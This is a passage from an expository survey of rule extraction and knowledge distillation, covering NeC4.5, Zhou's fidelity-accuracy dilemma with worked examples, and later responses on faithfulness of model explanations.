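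Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed this into what researchers now call knowledge distillation. In the abstract, they give the same practical motive, that a whole ensemble is cumbersome and may need too much computation to serve large numbers of users. They used the method to improve the acoustic model of a widely used commercial speech system.

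Distillation also passes on more information per case. NeC4.5 gives C4.5 only the winning class, so a 20–0 vote and an 11–9 vote produce the same label. In distillation, the second model learns from the first model's probabilities, known as soft labels, which distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones.

Hinton later applied this to trees. In 2017 he and Nicholas Frosst distilled a neural network into a "soft decision tree", which Bai and colleagues consider much harder to interpret than an ordinary tree. They adapted ordinary trees instead, by mixing the recorded label with the soft one:

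$$y_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\, y_{\text{hard}} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{soft}}.$$

Suppose a borrower defaulted, so the recorded label is 1, and the first model had estimated the probability of default at 0.65. With α = 0.4, the mixed label is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.79. The tree program then chooses its questions using the averages of these mixed labels instead of counts of defaults. With α = 1, the first model has no effect, and the result is an ordinary decision tree. NeC4.5 has no such setting because it always discards the recorded label. Bai and colleagues report that their trees performed relatively well and had fewer nodes than ordinary ones, which makes a tree easier to read.

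Lu and Lee's procedure is closer to NeC4.5, since their trees are also trained on random inputs labeled by a black-box model. But Lu and Lee leave out the original cases and aim to approximate the black-box model as closely as possible. Zhou and Jiang wanted accurate predictions, and Zhou argued in 2004 that someone with that goal need not consider whether the rules copy the network.

NeC4.5 came before several ideas that are now common, including training a more readable model on another model's labels, but there is much less evidence that it influenced them. Hinton and colleagues name the work of Caruana and his collaborators as their starting point. Bai and colleagues trace the history through Breiman and Shang, Hinton, and Frosst, and call Frosst and Hinton's 2017 soft tree the first attempt to use distillation for interpretability. They cite Zhou's later work on forests of decision trees,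 but their survey of related work omits NeC4.5, which had trained a readable model on a neural ensemble's labels thirteen years before the soft tree. Their claim is defensible if distillation must involve soft labels. If distillation only means training one model on another's answers, both NeC4.5 and the even older born-again trees came before the soft tree.

### Where the name came from

The phrase "twice-learning" does not appear in the abstracts of the 2003 and 2004 papers or in Zhou's *Learnware* (2016), a proposal for a market in reusable trained models. C4.5Rule-PANE's abstract calls the ensemble a "preprocess" for rule learning. *Learnware* cites REFNE as an attempt to make black-box models more comprehensible and NeC4.5 as a way to produce models that are both accurate and comprehensible.

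The term "twice-learning" had appeared by 2017, in a supplement to Zhou and Feng's *Deep Forest*, which introduced a method that stacks forests of decision trees in layers. Zhou and Feng suggested that if such a model grew too big, "the twice-learning strategy" might reduce it to a smaller one, and they cited NeC4.5. They named less storage and faster prediction as the benefits, which had also motivated model compression, and did not mention readability. They also cited a 2014 paper by Jimmy Ba and Caruana on training shallow networks to imitate deep ones, but for a benchmark score, without connecting it to twice-learning.

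## Should extracted rules copy the network or correct it?

REFNE's developers did not say whether users should prefer its high-fidelity or its high-accuracy configuration. Zhou addressed that question in a 2004 paper subtitled *Using Neural Networks or for Neural Networks?* He concluded that researchers were pursuing two different goals and judging both by the same criteria.

### One wrong answer is enough

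For any case $x$, let $h(x)$ be the correct class, $f_N(x)$ the network's answer and $f_R(x)$ the answer the rules give. Over a test set $X$, Zhou defines

$$\text{fidelity}_R = 1 - \Pr_{x \in X}[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy}_R = 1 - \Pr_{x \in X}[f_R(x) \neq h(x)].$$

Now add a test case $t$ that the network gets wrong. The rules lose accuracy if they give the network's answer for $t$, and lose fidelity if they give the correct one. With more than two classes, they could also give a different wrong answer and lose both. Rules can therefore score 100% on both measures only if the network makes no mistakes on the test set.

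Zhou wrote that nobody had recognized this fidelity-accuracy dilemma before. He cited six papers, including the one on REFNE, reporting that extracted rules could classify new cases better than the original network. Pushing such rules toward 100% fidelity would lower their accuracy to the network's.

Take 100 test cases, two classes and a network that is right on 90. Let $a$ be the number of network errors that the rules correct and $b$ the number of new errors they make. Then

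$$\text{fidelity}_R = 1 - \frac{a+b}{100}, \qquad \text{accuracy}_R = 0.90 + \frac{a-b}{100}.$$

| Rules | Errors corrected (a) | New errors (b) | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Six corrections | 6 | 0 | 94% | 96% |
| Six corrections, four new errors | 6 | 4 | 90% | 92% |
| Ten corrections | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Ten new errors | 0 | 10 | 90% | 80% |

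The accuracy of the rules can differ from the network's by at most one minus fidelity:

$$|\text{accuracy}_R - \text{accuracy}_N| \le 1 - \text{fidelity}_R.$$

This limit also holds with more than two classes, because wherever the rules and the network agree, they are both right or both wrong. The limit is tight at 99% fidelity, but at 90% the rules' accuracy in this example could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

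The dilemma concerns only the cases that the network gets wrong. Repairing the four new errors in the third row raises both fidelity, from 90% to 94%, and accuracy, from 92% to 96%. How much the two measures conflict therefore depends on whether the rules mostly correct errors or mostly add them. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, trained a decision tree to mimic a network that predicts whether a molecule will block a certain human enzyme. The network was right on 76.4% of molecules and the tree on 71.8%. The tree's new errors outnumbered its corrections by 4.6 per hundred molecules, so its fidelity was at most 95.4%. A closer copy of that network would probably have been more accurate too.

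### Two goals

Zhou's case for separating the goals starts with when to use a network. Networks and other methods, such as decision trees, often perform about equally well, and no method is best on every problem, so people should choose a network only where it is more accurate than the alternatives. Andrews and colleagues had written that rule extraction was meant to make networks more explainable. Zhou inferred that its main goal must be an accurate and comprehensible model, and that the network is only one tool for producing it.

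Zhou used the term rule extraction *using* neural networks for cases where the network is only a tool for producing good rules. Matching the network's behavior does not make the rules better for this purpose, so he dropped fidelity as a criterion and kept accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. On this view, users of REFNE should prefer the configuration that produces more accurate rules.

The secondary goal is to understand how a trained network works, which Zhou called rule extraction *for* neural networks. Here he kept fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility as criteria and dropped accuracy. Rules that outperform the network are undesirable here because they do not show what the network does.

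Zhou's ranking of the goals is open to doubt. A bank that already runs a network and has to justify the network's decisions cares most about rules that copy it, the goal Zhou calls secondary. But the distinction between the goals holds whichever one is ranked first.

A more serious problem is that fidelity can be useful even to someone who only wants accurate rules. C4.5Rule-PANE is meant to produce such rules, yet it fits C4.5 to the ensemble's answers. Fidelity is also easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require correct answers. If a hospital had 10,000 undiagnosed records and the rules matched the ensemble on 98% of them, the rules' accuracy on those patients would be within two percentage points of the ensemble's. Zhou was right that fidelity should not decide which finished rules are best for prediction, but it can help people build and check them.

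### How other researchers responded

Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, made a similar distinction for networks that process sequences. Accuracy is the right measure for someone who wants a model of the subject matter, and fidelity is the right measure for someone analyzing the network. He compared a faulty network to a sick patient, whose doctor gains little from an instrument that describes how the patient would be if healthy. He also wanted an ideal algorithm to let users choose between the two goals by setting a few parameters, much as REFNE's two configurations did.

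Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, endorsed Zhou's argument and complained that many researchers still judged their models by an ad hoc mix of measures, some of which conflicted. Bewley sees no coherent middle ground between replacing the black box with the readable model, in which case only the readable model's performance counts, and keeping the black box and using the readable model to study it.

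Zhou's proposal did not become standard practice. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and still listed all four FACC criteria together as measures of rule quality. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) cites Zhou for the two tasks and notes that earlier work on tree ensembles compared methods on predictive performance and neglected fidelity. It evaluates its own method on both predictive performance and fidelity.

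Even when the aim is to understand a network, it is useful to report both fidelity and accuracy, because fidelity alone cannot distinguish rules that correct the network's errors from rules that add new ones. Suppose an auditor has two rule sets for the network in the example above, each with 94% fidelity. One corrects six of the network's ten errors and has 96% accuracy. The other reproduces all ten errors, adds six of its own and has 84% accuracy. An auditor looking for wrongly refused loans would be better off with the second set, because it reveals all of the network's errors, though with six false alarms.

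Zhou therefore went too far in calling accuracy useless for this goal. But the example does not justify maximizing both measures, because the auditor uses accuracy to find out what kind of disagreements there are, and here higher accuracy is the worse result. Bewley makes a related point, calling it an "actively bad result" when the readable model generalizes better than the black box it is supposed to explain.

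### Fidelity on which cases?

Zhou's fidelity is an average over a test set, so it is a poor guide to any particular case. Johansson and colleagues estimate a range for the probability that the tree and the network agree at each endpoint of their tree, using training cases held back for the purpose. A chemist can then judge which kinds of molecule to trust the tree on.

Choosing which cases to compare is harder for an agent, such as a program that drives a simulated car, because each action affects which situations come next. Bewley notes that researchers could measure agreement in the situations the original agent encounters, in those its readable copy encounters, or in a few that matter most. The scores will generally differ. In one driving experiment Bewley describes, the largest decision trees reproduced the original program's choices on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized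 trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

Even a small rate of disagreement can matter here. If a copy differs from the original on one decision in 1,000, and the differences are independent, the chance of at least one difference in 1,000 decisions is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. After the first difference, the copy may face situations that the original never met.

### The same answers for different reasons

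Zhou wanted the second kind of rule extraction to reveal a network's "working mechanism", but his definition of fidelity compares only the rules' answers with the network's. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows how this can mislead. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model that approximated its predictions using race and other factors, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS does not use race.

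Part of this problem comes from testing only on realistic cases, in which race, age and criminal history are correlated. Changing only a defendant's recorded race would expose the difference, because the approximation's prediction would change and a race-blind program's would not. REFNE's random queries also break up such correlations, which helps someone who wants to know which attributes a network responds to.

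A rule list can give the same answers as twenty voting networks on every possible input and still reach them by a different process. Bonasera and Carrizosa therefore distinguish external fidelity, which concerns the answers, from internal fidelity, which concerns the process that produces them. A common way to estimate internal fidelity is to rank the attributes by importance in both models and compare the rankings. This is indirect evidence at best, and Bonasera and Carrizosa note that importance scores can mislead when attributes are correlated.

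### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it were completely faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which explanations fall in the other 10%.

Perfect copies exist for some networks. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a network's parameters into a rule list that gives the same prediction as the network on every input, and therefore has the same accuracy. Zhou's two goals coincide if people can read such a list, as Rudin's argument implies, but a list too long to read achieves neither goal.

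Rudin's argument also applies only to explanations that try to cover most of a model's behavior. A single rule such as "the network refuses every applicant with three missed payments" can be exactly true without describing the network's other decisions. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a set of rules exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input, and treats this as desirable because such rules come close to replacing the network, but an auditor with one specific question may not need an exhaustive set.

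For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants models that people can read in the first place. This is close to Zhou's main goal, but Rudin doubts that people need a black box to reach it. On structured data with meaningful attributes, she writes, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Rudin's team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

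Zhou had already accepted that people should use another method if it is more accurate than a network. He and Rudin differ mainly on how often a network is worth the extra effort. The ensembles in the Cluj-Napoca experiments were more accurate than C4.5, which supports Zhou. But Rudin also objects to judging readable models by decades-old tree programs, and a newer program might have narrowed the gap.

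### Copying and accuracy in distillation

Distillation researchers call the first model the "teacher" and the second the "student". In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a student to imitate a teacher of the same design, which sorted small photographs into 100 classes. As they added artificial images to the student's training data, it copied the teacher more closely but became less accurate. Such a student can outperform its teacher only by failing to copy it, so Zhou's dilemma applies here too.

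When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, students that copied it more closely were slightly more accurate. The ensemble was much more accurate than the student, so most of their disagreements that affected accuracy must have been the student's errors. Stanton and colleagues conclude that fidelity matters here even if accuracy is the only goal. Zhou's group was also learning from ensembles, so this counts against his claim that fidelity has nothing to do with that goal. But the link is loose, since students trained on the images their teacher had learned from were more accurate but less faithful than students trained on fresh images.

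A student and teacher can also agree because both are usually right. If one is right on 96% of cases and the other on 90%, they must agree on at least 86%, even if neither learned from the other. To control for this, Stanton and colleagues trained other students in the same way from a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own student did. Rule extraction needs the same control, because a high fidelity score may mean only that the rules and the network are both accurate.

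In a footnote, Zhou guessed that the dilemma depends partly on how many training examples are available, and left the question to future work. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, provide some relevant evidence. They gave students only part of the teacher's training data, again using photographs in 100 classes:

| Share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with recorded labels | Accuracy with the teacher's outputs |
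|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

Across several data sets and amounts of data, gains were larger where the student agreed more closely with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%. Copying seems to help most when the student has little data. This fits Zhou's guess, but the teacher in these experiments was trained on up to ten times as many examples as the students in the table. Zhou and Jiang trained the ensemble and C4.5 on the same cases, so their ensemble had no extra data.

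### What counts as a faithful explanation?

Recent research often separates faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, from plausibility, or how convincing people find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg and applies it to verbal descriptions of what a model is doing. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" can be convincing but false. Zhou's warning about accuracy also applies here, because neither a correct answer nor a convincing description shows how a model reached its output.

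His way of measuring fidelity carries over less well. The 2026 paper cites work by Adebayo and others showing that some explanation methods give the same output after researchers randomize the model's weights, so they explain nothing about the model. Extracted rules should pass that test, because randomizing the weights changes the answers the rules are learned from. But the paper also calls for testing whether an explanation correctly predicts how the model behaves under intervention. Rules based only on inputs and outputs cannot predict what will happen if a researcher switches off one unit inside a network.

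Researchers also disagree about how to score faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyzes criteria that rank the same explanations differently. It breaks each criterion into a choice of comparisons, a way to assess the model's response and a way to combine the assessments. In those terms, Zhou compared answers on test cases, marked each pair as the same or different, and took the average. Bewley's alternatives change which cases are compared, while Johansson and colleagues replace the single average with separate estimates for different kinds of case.

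Some people extract rules to learn about the world, which is neither of Zhou's goals. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model can be wrong about how the phenomenon itself works. The four equally accurate rule sets in the leukemia study illustrate the difficulty. According to the 2026 paper, researchers have to bring in knowledge of the real mechanism some other way, for example by selecting training data in which a known confounder no longer tracks the diagnosis.
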